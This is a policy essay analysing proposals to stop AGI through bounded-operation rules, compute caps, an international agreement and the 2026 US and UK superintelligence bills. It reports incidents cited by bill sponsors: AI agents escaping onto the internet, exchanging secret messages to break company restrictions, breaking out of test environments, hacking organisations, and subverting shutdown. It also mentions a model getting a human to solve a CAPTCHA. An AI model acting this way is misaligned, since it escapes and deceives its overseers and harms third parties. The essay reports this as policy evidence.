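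A US regulator could not impose a bounded-operation rule under existing law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) studied whether courts would uphold a requirement that developers get approval before training or releasing a model. They favour such a requirement, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to superintelligence, but they conclude that Congress would first have to pass a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. No agency has this for AI capabilities. NIST can set standards but can't enforce them, and the Defense Production Act lets the president secure scarce supplies, not keep a product off the market.

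Ball agrees that the president lacks clear authority for mandatory vetting, as Lawfare reports. The June 2026 order says it creates no licensing requirement, and Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific power to block a model.

Even with authority from Congress, the regulator would have to write detailed rules. A significant rule normally goes through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. OpenAI went from the full release of GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in about two months. Congress could exempt the regulator from some of these steps, as Mark and Scher urge.

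The harder obstacle is the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model. They don't expect courts to protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because these are instructions to a machine. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, would extend protection to a company's choices about training data and how a model should behave. If the Supreme Court agreed, requiring a licence to train a model would mean requiring one to make editorial decisions. The Court has not yet ruled on these questions. Even the declaration stage of a bounded-operation rule might be challenged, since Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, argue that laws requiring AI companies to disclose information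 may conflict with the First Amendment.

If courts treat AI as speech, a bounded-operation rule has a serious problem because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A government that licenses speech must usually have clear standards, decide promptly, allow appeals to a court, and justify any refusal. Mark and Scher think an approval requirement could survive because a court may see it as regulating software's function rather than its expression, in which case these safeguards would not be required. An outright moratorium would be riskier because courts might treat it as a direct ban on publication, which the government can defend only by proving direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A developer could argue that a test nobody can pass amounts to a moratorium.

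Resource bounds therefore seem easier to defend in court than task bounds, because a limit on computation or self-copying restricts conduct. A rule against explaining how to make a pathogen restricts content, so the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could do this for biological weapons, by analogy with a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid training for terrorist groups. They are less confident about loss of control, which a judge might find too speculative. A regulator could avoid much of this litigation by relying on resource bounds, but these are less likely than task bounds to stop a general agent, which can probably meet them.

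## The objection that the rule would not stop AGI

Even a rule that survived the courts might fail to stop AGI. Some critics take the advocates' worry seriously but think a bounded-operation rule is the wrong way to address it. Tools may turn into agents, because agents are more useful. Developers may combine bounded parts into a general system, or find algorithms that achieve more with the permitted amount of computation. A tool that never becomes an agent can also do great harm if people misuse it.

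### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, made the best-known case against tool AI in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen was answering Karnofsky's idea that software should recommend an action and leave a person to carry it out. Branwen argued that agents will outcompete such tools in the market and be more intelligent.

The market argument starts from Amdahl's law in computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slower steps come to dominate the total time. If a person's review takes up a share *h* of the time, faster software can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In high-frequency trading, for example, if a supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can never more than double the firm's speed. This limit severely handicaps the firm against a rival with no supervisor.

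As the software improves, people also have less to add. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, and people now do little beyond preparing openings. Customers also want results more than advice, and would rather be driven to a destination than given good directions.

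The argument about intelligence is that an agent can use its ability to act in order to learn, by choosing which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. For example, a clinical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. Branwen also offers a short proof that an agent does as well as a tool where acting is useless, because it can act as a tool by only reporting an answer, and better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act. It also compares only performance, and an agent that could behave like a tool may not do so.

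Later models give this argument some support. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. But o3 was still built on a model trained to predict fixed text, and a company can train a model this way and sell it as something that only answers questions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such a product might not stay passive, because AIs become more driven as developers train them to solve harder problems, whether or not the developers want this. One of its examples is an OpenAI model that thought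 of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep software out of websites.

The market has moved as Branwen predicted, with OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse now competing to run their customers' errands. No law prohibited these products, though, so their success shows only what companies build when they are free to choose. Branwen accepts that legal regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects that the pressure to adopt them will remain.

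That pressure would fall on the definition of a tool. Dots can complete purchases once the user approves them, and a company could argue that this makes the product a tool with a person in charge. The argument weakens as users begin to approve purchases out of habit. Branwen saw signs of this in the American drone programme, where the workload was slowly turning human controllers into rubber stamps. A regulator would have to judge how carefully people review what they approve, which is much harder to inspect than whether the software has an approval button.

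Aguirre concedes in a footnote to *Keep the Future Human* that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training "myopic" systems that plan badly, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would make a system less useful for long projects, so developers would adopt it only if the law also bound their competitors.

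### Bounded parts and a general whole

Aguirre recommends combining AI components and ordinary software into composite systems. Some components could be black boxes, but none would come close to AGI. Only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. This resembles Drexler's collection of services, and it raises the question of how the whole differs from what Aguirre wants to ban.

His answer is that people would strictly control the composite. He means that people are centrally involved in what it does and don't delegate the key decisions, and that guarantees limit the scope of anything it does by itself. The composite has the generality and intelligence of an AGI but not its unrestricted autonomy. On a natural reading of Aguirre's tiers, it belongs in RT-2 while people make the decisions and moves to RT-3 once they stop.

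Very little may separate a chain of bounded tools from an autonomous system. Suppose a drug company links one program that reads the scientific literature, another that designs molecules, a third that runs laboratory robots and a fourth that orders supplies. A chemist approves each handover. If a cycle takes an hour and the chemist's approvals take up 54 minutes of it, even infinitely fast software would save only six minutes. Removing the chemist would make the cycle ten times as fast, and would require no new training and hardly any new code. Branwen's argument applies to this company as much as to a trading firm.

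The design has an advantage over a single large neural network because engineers can inspect and limit what passes between the parts. Aguirre notes that AI components might communicate more efficiently in ways people can't follow, but says that human understanding should take priority. He admits that composites may take more engineering than one large model, and hopes that limits on computation will make them the more practical choice.

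However, limiting each tool doesn't automatically limit a system that combines them. A molecule-design program that can only output structures and a purchasing program that can only order listed chemicals might together produce a poison that neither could produce alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan's pair of models, each safe by itself, has the same problem. A regulator would need a safety case for the combined system, and a new one whenever the company added a tool.

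Aguirre's compute accounting helps if the parts are large, since ten models of 10²⁶ FLOP working together would reach his cap. It does nothing about small parts, because AlphaFold took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a system combining a million tools of that size would use a fifth of the permitted amount.

### More from the same computation

A reader who had written a rival plan identified algorithmic progress as the main weakness of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*. Regulators can monitor large data centres, but this does not easily stop researchers from finding better ways to train AI.

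Algorithmic progress in language models seems slightly faster than the factor of 2.5 a year that Aguirre cites for image recognition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Another study found a factor of about 3, and Amodei guessed 4. At a factor of 3, a model that would now need ten times Aguirre's cap would fit under it in about two years. A regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year at that rate to hold the ability of permitted models constant.

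Aguirre accepts that his caps may have to be lowered as methods improve, but each cut would also outlaw models that developers had trained legally, unless the agency in charge exempted them. The caps might also speed up the progress that undermines them. Aguirre expects companies to respond by making smaller systems better and more specialised. According to Lorica, Anthropic similarly worries that limits on pretraining would lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and to use the time to find better training methods.

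A partial reply is that some algorithms help much more in large training runs, so a cap on training size would also slow progress in methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Davidson thinks the effect exists but is probably too small to significantly slow AI-driven research.

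Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of each year's published methods and public data, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of Aguirre's cap, so the proportions could be different at the frontier. If they are similar, a government that wanted to slow this progress would have to control how people collect and filter text as well as how they design models.

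Evidence from 2026 suggests that the pace can change abruptly. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

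Loss falls when developers use more computation as well as when they use it better, so the change doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, an online comment, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved to larger runs. A compute cap could have stopped the larger runs but not the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI's test sample was small. If even part of the acceleration came from better methods, a regulator that had scheduled cuts to the cap based on the earlier trend would have fallen behind within months.

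To pace AI development, Pachocki would have developers adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would catch capability gains from better pretraining methods, which a compute cap misses. But Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect capability gained through reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as about equal. Choosing the limit is also hard because, as Yudkowsky remarks in Mowshowitz's article, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

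AI can now contribute to this research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of compute, though one could still slow it later. ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI targets this process. A compute cap restricts it only indirectly, by limiting the models that do the research and the experiments they can run.

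More efficient training methods make violations of ControlAI's ban on unbounded AI harder to find, though the violations remain illegal. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match GPT-4 four years later with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of the amount that requires a training licence. A site just small enough to avoid ControlAI's compute licence could finish that training run in a month.

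### Dangerous tools

A developer might show that a virus-designing system is limited to its task as convincingly as one could for AlphaFold. The system would still be extremely dangerous, because the harm lies within its declared task. ControlAI and Aguirre both make some provision for such systems, but a rule that only required developers to state and respect a task bound would allow them.

Aguirre considers misuse a serious risk because a powerful tool could replace skilled, loyal accomplices. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists, pay them and persuade them to commit a serious crime. He thinks improved versions of current safeguards may be enough while companies control access. Because those safeguards fail in open models, he wants strong restrictions on what companies may release. He says tools are probably manageable if they stay about as capable as the best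 systems of early 2025, but developers have since built far more capable systems.

Most advocates of a halt would answer that misuse is a lesser danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) agree that most large-scale risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance, come from increasingly capable tools. They think humanity could probably survive these, but not an AI that permanently took power from people. On this view, a rule that stopped AGI would be worth having even if it left misuse to other laws.

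Tools for AI research are an exception, because misusing one could itself lead to AGI. A narrow program that only finds more efficient training methods could help its owner build an AGI. Under Aguirre's tiers, it might count as RT-1, with no duties before training. ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI would probably cover it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and published their draft in November 2025. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto, and a technical body to run the inspections. The main restriction is on training:

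| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

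The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set it below the training compute of the leading models of August 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. To enforce it, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper limit.

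The agreement also restricts research to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues argue that if the computation needed for dangerous AI kept falling threefold a year, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also be sudden. They cite one estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Countries would therefore control or ban work on better training methods for general AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. The restricted methods include data preparation, so the agreement could cover the gains that Patel and Han found there.

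Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers. Restricting the research would be legally harder in the United States than requiring a licence to train models. As a precedent, they cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such secrecy is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb.

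The draft favours narrow systems. It encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, if the research does not advance general abilities. The technical body could also let developers exceed the upper limit for self-driving cars, medical technology and other work it considers safe. Someone still has to decide what counts as narrow, which may be difficult even for cars, since Aguirre observes that driving reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world.

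Except in such cases, a developer can't get permission for a large run by arguing that the system will be bounded. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate abilities directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before it is trained. They regulate computation instead because inspectors can measure it in advance. They also doubt that regulators know how to make advanced AI safe, so a regulator could approve a persuasive but mistaken safety case. Under the draft agreement, governments would lift the restrictions only when the whole field had improved, for instance after alignment researchers had had several years of success. Inspectors would not have to prove that a project was aiming at superintelligence, since the agreement presumes this of any unauthorised development that breaks its training limits.

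This makes the agreement much stricter on new general models than a bounded-operation rule, but more lenient on old ones. Companies could keep running existing models, and users could still prompt them to act as agents. Scher and colleagues accepted this because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. They warned that if an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new models. If Davidson is right that AI has already doubled the speed of research, that warning may apply to the models of 2026, in which case a freeze on training would no longer be enough.

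## How openly the proposals say that they would stop AGI

A burden-of-proof law can stop AGI without mentioning it, so a reader may suspect that its authors are hiding a ban from the public. The reader can mostly settle this by checking in the documents whether the authors name AGI as the thing they would stop, say that present general models would fail to meet the burden of proof, and say when the prohibition would end.

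ControlAI wrote two of the five main documents, its plan *A Narrow Path* and its letter to the White House. Aguirre's essay is the third, and the other two are public appeals. The Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories ranged from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a longer list of principles from a coalition of campaigners, followed in March 2026. It also deals with the concentration of power and companies' legal responsibility for harm.

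| Document | Date and audience | What the authors would stop | Would present general models fail? | When would the prohibition end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | October 2024, policymakers | Superintelligence, and AI whose dangerous capabilities nobody can bound | Not stated | No date, but the plan is meant to hold for at least 20 years |
| ControlAI's letter | 14 March 2025, the White House | Superintelligence and unbounded AI, after a warning about AGI | Not stated | Not stated |
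| Keep the Future Human | March 2025, general readers | AGI and superintelligence | No, governments should manage them | When people can make AGI safe and controllable, and choose to build it |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025, the public | Superintelligence | Not stated | When there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and strong public buy-in |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026, the public and politicians | Superintelligence, and designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown | Not stated | For superintelligence, on the same two conditions as the Statement |

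All five proposals openly state that they aim to stop AGI. They are less open about the likely effect on products that people already use, which only Aguirre discusses.

### What the advocates wrote

Aguirre is the most open about stopping AGI. He calls his chapter "How to not build AGI" and describes its measures as a way to "implement and maintain prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence". He hopes the threat of liability will lead companies "to simply not develop full AGI" until they can make it trustworthy.

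The law Aguirre proposes is milder than his title. He says governments must prohibit some developments, primarily a runaway to superintelligence, and manage others, including the powerful general systems that already exist. AGI falls between the two. He writes of systems that need enormous care "if they are developed at all", but his tiers would let a developer with enough evidence build one. If a legislator copied the measures into a bill without the essay, the law would contain no outright ban on AGI. Aguirre is open about stopping AGI in his commentary, which the voters who had to live under the law would not necessarily read.

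The chapter is also inconsistent about how strict the law would be. In the main text, Aguirre asks for quantitative guarantees of safety "before development" at the top of the licensing scale. Under the tiers, an AGI developer needs only an approved safety plan before training and must provide the guarantee before release. The main text's version is much closer to a ban, because the developer would have to guarantee the safety of a system that did not exist yet.

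When Aguirre wrote that governments should manage existing general models, all of them were under his compute cap. At least one current model is probably over it, so the essay gives a reader in December 2026 a wrong impression of what the plan would do. Aguirre concealed nothing, and the impression is wrong only because models have grown since he wrote the essay.

He is fairly specific about how the prohibition might end. He says people might one day choose to create a controllable AGI, or even decide that machines would run the world better than they do. He wants them to make that choice with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after a global discussion that isn't limited to a few technology executives. He gives no date and doesn't say who would decide that the discussion was over.

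ControlAI's letter begins with the kinds of AI that the United States "could safely build", which suited a White House that wanted American dominance in AI. But the next paragraph warns that AGI "would severely endanger global and national security", and the one about the Doomsday Machine ends with everyone dying, so an official who read two pages would know what ControlAI feared.

The official might still be confused about what ControlAI wanted to forbid. The letter compares AGI to the Doomsday Machine, but its conclusion and its list of prohibitions name superintelligence, not AGI. ControlAI runs the two together because it expects companies to hand their research over to AGI as soon as they have it, after which AI would improve itself and no country or company would control what happened next. If that is right, permitting AGI means permitting superintelligence shortly afterwards. A court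 would still distinguish between them, and an official who read only the recommendations could reasonably conclude that human-level AI would stay legal. It would stay legal only if its developer could comply with the ban on unbounded AI, and the letter doesn't estimate how likely that is.

Miotti came closest to an answer in his podcast interview about *A Narrow Path*, when he said that nobody had yet bounded a general system. The plan bans unbounded systems, so it seems that every general model of 2024 would have broken its rules, but readers have to combine the two claims themselves to see this.

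The Statement on Superintelligence asks for less than Aguirre's essay did seven months earlier, although Aguirre runs the institute that published it. Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, so a system that only equalled human experts would remain legal. Because the wording is deliberately vague, someone who welcomes AGI and fears only what comes after it could sign sincerely, which makes the signatures poor evidence of support for tool-only AI.

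The authors may not discuss present models simply because they don't know whether those models would pass. That depends on the regulator and how much evidence it demands, and some of Tegmark's remarks suggest a strict test while others suggest a lenient one. But the authors could easily have stated this uncertainty. Readers most needed to know that the rule might remove ChatGPT from sale, depending on the regulator.

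### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In 2026 the campaign moved from proposing burdens of proof towards proposing explicit bans. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Senator Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He sponsors the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

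The sponsors introduced the bill on Wednesday 23 September 2026, as Stan (2026) reported that week in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that it still had no number that afternoon. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, gives the date as 3 September, but the sponsors only announced the bill that day. In its press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office called it "forthcoming legislation".

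The definition of superintelligence appears to have changed in the three weeks between the dates. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which accompanied the announcement, gave two alternative tests. Under the first, a system would count as superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it until they did. Under the second, it would count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

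Because the definition includes the word "match", an AGI that was only as good as human experts would be an illegal superintelligence. A system that only answered questions might also count as one, because the first test does not mention autonomy. Aguirre would permit a general, expert but passive system as a tool, but its makers could go to prison under this definition.

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. According to the summary, the new federal agency would "supervise the destruction" of systems that meet the definition, which would include GPT-6 Astra if Brockman was right.

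Reports of the bill as introduced on 23 September describe a higher threshold. Stan says the first test covers a system that *beats* human performance in *most* domains or tasks. Roll Call also uses "exceeds", as does *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), from the Associated Press, which saw the bill first. If these reports are exact, the sponsors removed "match", and an AI that only equalled human performance would not be banned.

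The change may make less difference than it seems. AI systems have uneven abilities, so a real system is ahead of people in some fields and behind in others. A model that is "at human level" overall could easily be ahead in most fields. Much also depends on which humans a court compares it with. GPT-6 Astra probably outperforms an average adult on most written tasks, but outperforming the best specialist in each field is far harder.

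### The pause and the penalties

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which, according to Stan, means any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. ControlAI chose the same threshold for its training licence. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. He is right if only the threshold is considered, because AlphaFold is far below it.

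Some general models would escape the pause too, because better training methods let developers train more capable models below any fixed threshold. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP when the sponsors introduced the bill could match one that would have needed almost 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the release of GPT-4, three and a half years earlier (3^3.5 ≈ 47). The ban on superintelligence would still apply to that model, because the bill's definition of superintelligence has no minimum amount of computation.

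The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The nearest precedent suggests that this could take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but it opened a year later and had no director until January 2012 because Republican senators blocked the appointment. Here, opponents of the pause would instead want the department staffed quickly, while supporters of a longer halt could get one by delaying its appointments or its rules. A government friendly to the companies could also end the pause early by issuing weak rules.

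After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The bill therefore contains all three ways of halting AGI: a ban by name, a computation threshold, and a requirement to get permission. The department would decide how much a developer has to prove.

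People who violated or tried to evade the ban or the pause could be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, this means forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. Because it is unclear exactly what the definition covers, an engineer who risks 20 years in prison will avoid any work near its limits, so the law would deter a good deal of work that a court might have found legal. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand.

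### Whether the bill bans the AI of today

The sponsors' own press release strongly supports Reason's charge that AI already in use has the banned traits. In it, Casar says that AI models have become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and in the next sentence he says that Congress should immediately ban AI systems "too powerful to control".

The release gives the example of over 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own in July 2026, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. MeriTalk adds that Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from outside evaluators' test environments and got into the systems of three real organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after testers mistakenly gave it internet access. Sanders and Casar use these incidents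 as evidence that the law is urgent, but the incidents also make it harder for them to say that the law concerns only future systems.

Casar also highlighted a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. A ban on the capacity to deceive would cover nearly every chatbot on the market, because any model that can write a convincing story can also write a convincing lie.

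The sponsors' documents are inconsistent about what would happen to such a model. The press release lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those the bill bans. In the summary issued the same day, the agency supervises the removal of these abilities and reserves destruction for superintelligence itself. Stan, describing the later text, says the department would treat a model's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. If the milder versions are right, OpenAI could keep selling a model after removing the ability. This would be a reasonable answer to Reason, but only if someone can remove the ability.

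Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI. That shows the pause wouldn't apply to AlphaFold, which few critics had disputed, but it leaves open whether the ban would apply to GPT-6 Astra.

Critics have exaggerated as well. A widely read post by the AI commentator Andrew Curran, which Marcus reproduces, announced that "all AI development in the United States" would be paused, which is far from true given the bill's threshold. Daniel Castro (2026), the president of the think tank ITIF, called "banning advances in artificial intelligence" a profound mistake, which implies that the sponsors wanted to stop every improvement. Marcus objects to the bill but not to Sanders's own post about it, which he says focuses on "a defensible subset of the bill". That post mentioned a pause and not the ban, but Sanders can hardly have been hiding the ban, since his office put it in the headline of that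 day's press release.

The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The day before its introduction, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill's supporters in the industry include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. Even some AI safety campaigners did not fully support it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with confronting the risk but wanted "a more measured approach".

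Casar acknowledged another obstacle: some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on such an agreement, and would use export controls to hinder superintelligence abroad. But the American ban would not depend on other countries acting first.

### The British bill

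ControlAI approached the definition differently in Britain. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the organisation wrote the text with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

The definition, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. An AI does not have to match human intelligence to be covered. The definition is close to the second American test and to the light requirement that Tegmark said he would start with.

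By this definition, a system that solved every open problem in mathematics but could not get past the police or the army would not be a superintelligence, while a narrow hacking program that could disable the government's communications might be. The word "superintelligence" in the title is therefore misleading, but the definition does reflect ControlAI's fear of losing human control. It also avoids having to decide which humans an AI must outperform. A court would instead have to judge whether a system *could* defeat the authorities, preferably without a real-world test.

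An AGI would be illegal only if it had that ability, so the definition alone is a much weaker barrier to AGI than "match or exceed". But the bill would also "monitor and restrict the precursors" of superintelligence, and these limits may do more to stop AGI than the main prohibition. The leading companies would have to change how they work immediately if precursors include the automation of AI research, whereas most general models could continue if they include only attempts to escape human control. ControlAI's description of the bill doesn't say which abilities count as precursors, and it doesn't mention unbounded AI or safety cases, which were central to the 2025 letter.

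Sobel began his speech to the House of Commons with the benefits of AI for science, medicine and prosperity, as ControlAI's letter does. He then said that superintelligence "would not be a tool that we can leverage" but an entity able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. Whether the bill leaves ordinary AI alone depends on those precursors, but a listener would have concluded that it does.

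The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It has more support in Parliament than most proposals of its kind. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September asking him to back it. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

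The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, so it has very little chance of passing. Sobel had introduced it through the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill. Pinsent Masons points out that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time and they usually lack the government's support. The bill is probably most useful to ControlAI as a model, since the organisation says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

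### Whether a named ban is more candid

Roll Call explains superintelligence in the usual way, as something beyond AGI. A voter who hears that Congress might ban it will picture a machine that nobody has built. The bill would ban much more than that because its definition includes the words "match or exceed". Its name is therefore misleading in a way that "developers must show that their systems are safe" is not.

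Yet the named ban is far easier to check, because anyone can compare a particular model with the summary of 3 September and argue about whether the model matches people across a broad range of tasks. Reason's critics could object to the bill because the sponsors had written down what they wanted to forbid, which also gave the sponsors something definite to defend or amend. If the sponsors did remove "match" before introducing the bill, public argument over it worked roughly as it should.

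Nobody can do the same with ControlAI's ban on unbounded AI, because whether GPT-6 Astra would fail depends on which safety cases a future regulator accepted. If a company asked the sponsors of such a law whether its product was about to become illegal, even honest sponsors could not give a clear answer, and opponents could only dispute predictions about the regulator's decisions. The broad definition therefore makes it clearer to a legislature what it would be prohibiting, despite the definition's misleading name. This advantage shrinks if much of the prohibition is in a list of precursors that few people read.

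Advocates of a burden of proof could close most of the gap in openness by publishing their own forecast of the requirement's effects alongside its text. Aguirre does this for AGI when he says he hopes companies will not build it. Advocates could go further by listing the leading general models on sale and saying whether each model's developer could probably meet the requirement on the day it took effect.

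## Whether anyone can demonstrate the bounds of a general model

A forecast like this depends on what developers can demonstrate. They could offer a long run of tests without a failure, an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability, an enclosure that the model can't leave, or a mathematical proof. AlphaFold's developer could make much of the case with any of these. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), states that developers cannot yet guarantee that general agents will always behave as intended. AISI is a government body that tests new models before release.

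### Three million clean trials

Aguirre wants a number and a reason to believe it, and testing is the most direct way to get both. By the 3/*n* formula, showing a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million independent trials without a failure. This is more practical than it sounds, because a thousand copies of an agent can finish that many ten-minute trials in three weeks.

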